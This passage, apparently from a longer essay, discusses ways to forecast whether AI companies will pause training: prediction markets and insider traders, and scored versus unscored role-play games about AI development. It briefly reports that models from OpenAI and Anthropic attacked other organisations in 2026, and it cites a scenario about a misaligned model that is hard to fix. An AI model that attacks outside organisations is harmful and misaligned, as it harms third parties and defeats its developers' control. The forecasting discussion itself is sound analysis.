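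Another difference is inside information, since none of Green and Armstrong's participants were present for the real decision. Kalshi's contract bans company employees and anyone else with confidential information from trading, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. Manifold's AI markets have had well-informed traders. A Manifold market anticipated the statement on the risk of extinction from AI that a group of prominent people published in 2023. One trader, quoted in *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement*, had signed the statement, heard when it would appear, and stayed up to bet as soon as it was public.

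*Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* describes how the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, wanted the Manifold market that predicted it removed. Manifold said it had no policy of deleting markets to protect confidential plans, and suggested ways to make this one less visible.

A forecast of a training pause could also affect the decision itself, whereas the students and specialists who forecast disputes from 1961 or 1975 could not have influenced those disputes. 24/7 Wall St. told investors in AI infrastructure that a 40% chance was too high to ignore, at a time when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Managers might then have been less willing to pause because they feared a fall in the share price, or more willing because investors already expected a pause. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day the delay made headlines,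 but index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway, so the rise shows little about what investors thought of the delay.

### Role-play about AI developers

Acting out a conflict was the most accurate forecasting method in Green and Armstrong's research, with a hit rate of 62%, and it seems well suited to a contest between a few AI companies and governments. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 role-play games about the future of AI, with between three and 70 players.

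In the earlier games, players chose roles such as a president or the head of a technology company. A game had four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. In each turn, players negotiated and took private and public actions, and a facilitator told them the results. A later version had eight fixed roles, two each for the US government, the Chinese government, Alphabet and Tencent. Players assigned researchers to projects, and dice rolls determined whether the projects succeeded.

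In almost all the later games, players kept putting all the resources they could into more advanced AI, even after earlier advances had proved dangerous. Cooperation on safety was easier when it began early or when players recognised a common threat, for example after a major accident. Both patterns resemble the events of 2026. After their models attacked other organisations, OpenAI and Anthropic briefly paused some training, called for coordination and continued to release new models. But such broad patterns could fit many possible histories, and the games did not predict which company would pause, when or for how long.

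Avin and colleagues did not score their games against real decisions, and the design would make scoring difficult. They wanted to train people and explore possible futures, so they encouraged players to choose, about one time in ten, an action the players thought had only a 10% chance of happening. The facilitator decided many of the results based on their own view of the world. Players also knew much less about the aims and powers of an AI laboratory's head than about those of a president. Green's sessions were easier to score because each ended with a choice from a fixed list.

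No later role-play about AI developers seems to have been scored in this way either. The recent games with language models described earlier were about governments, not AI companies. Written scenarios do cover AI companies. In one from the discussion of *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, Anthropic struggles to fix a misaligned model until its lead has shrunk to a month and its staff are eager to release something. But one writer decides every move in such a story, as in role thinking, which did not improve forecasts.

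The review of its delay that Anthropic has promised for January 2027 would make a good test. Before then, researchers could ask ten groups to play Anthropic's chief executive, its heads of safety and product, OpenAI's chief executive and a government official. Each group would choose whether to start the training run, extend the delay or start with new restrictions. The researchers would publish the groups' choices in advance, along with forecasts from AI specialists and generalists who had read the same briefing. They would also need Anthropic, or one of the evaluators working inside it, to confirm what the company did.
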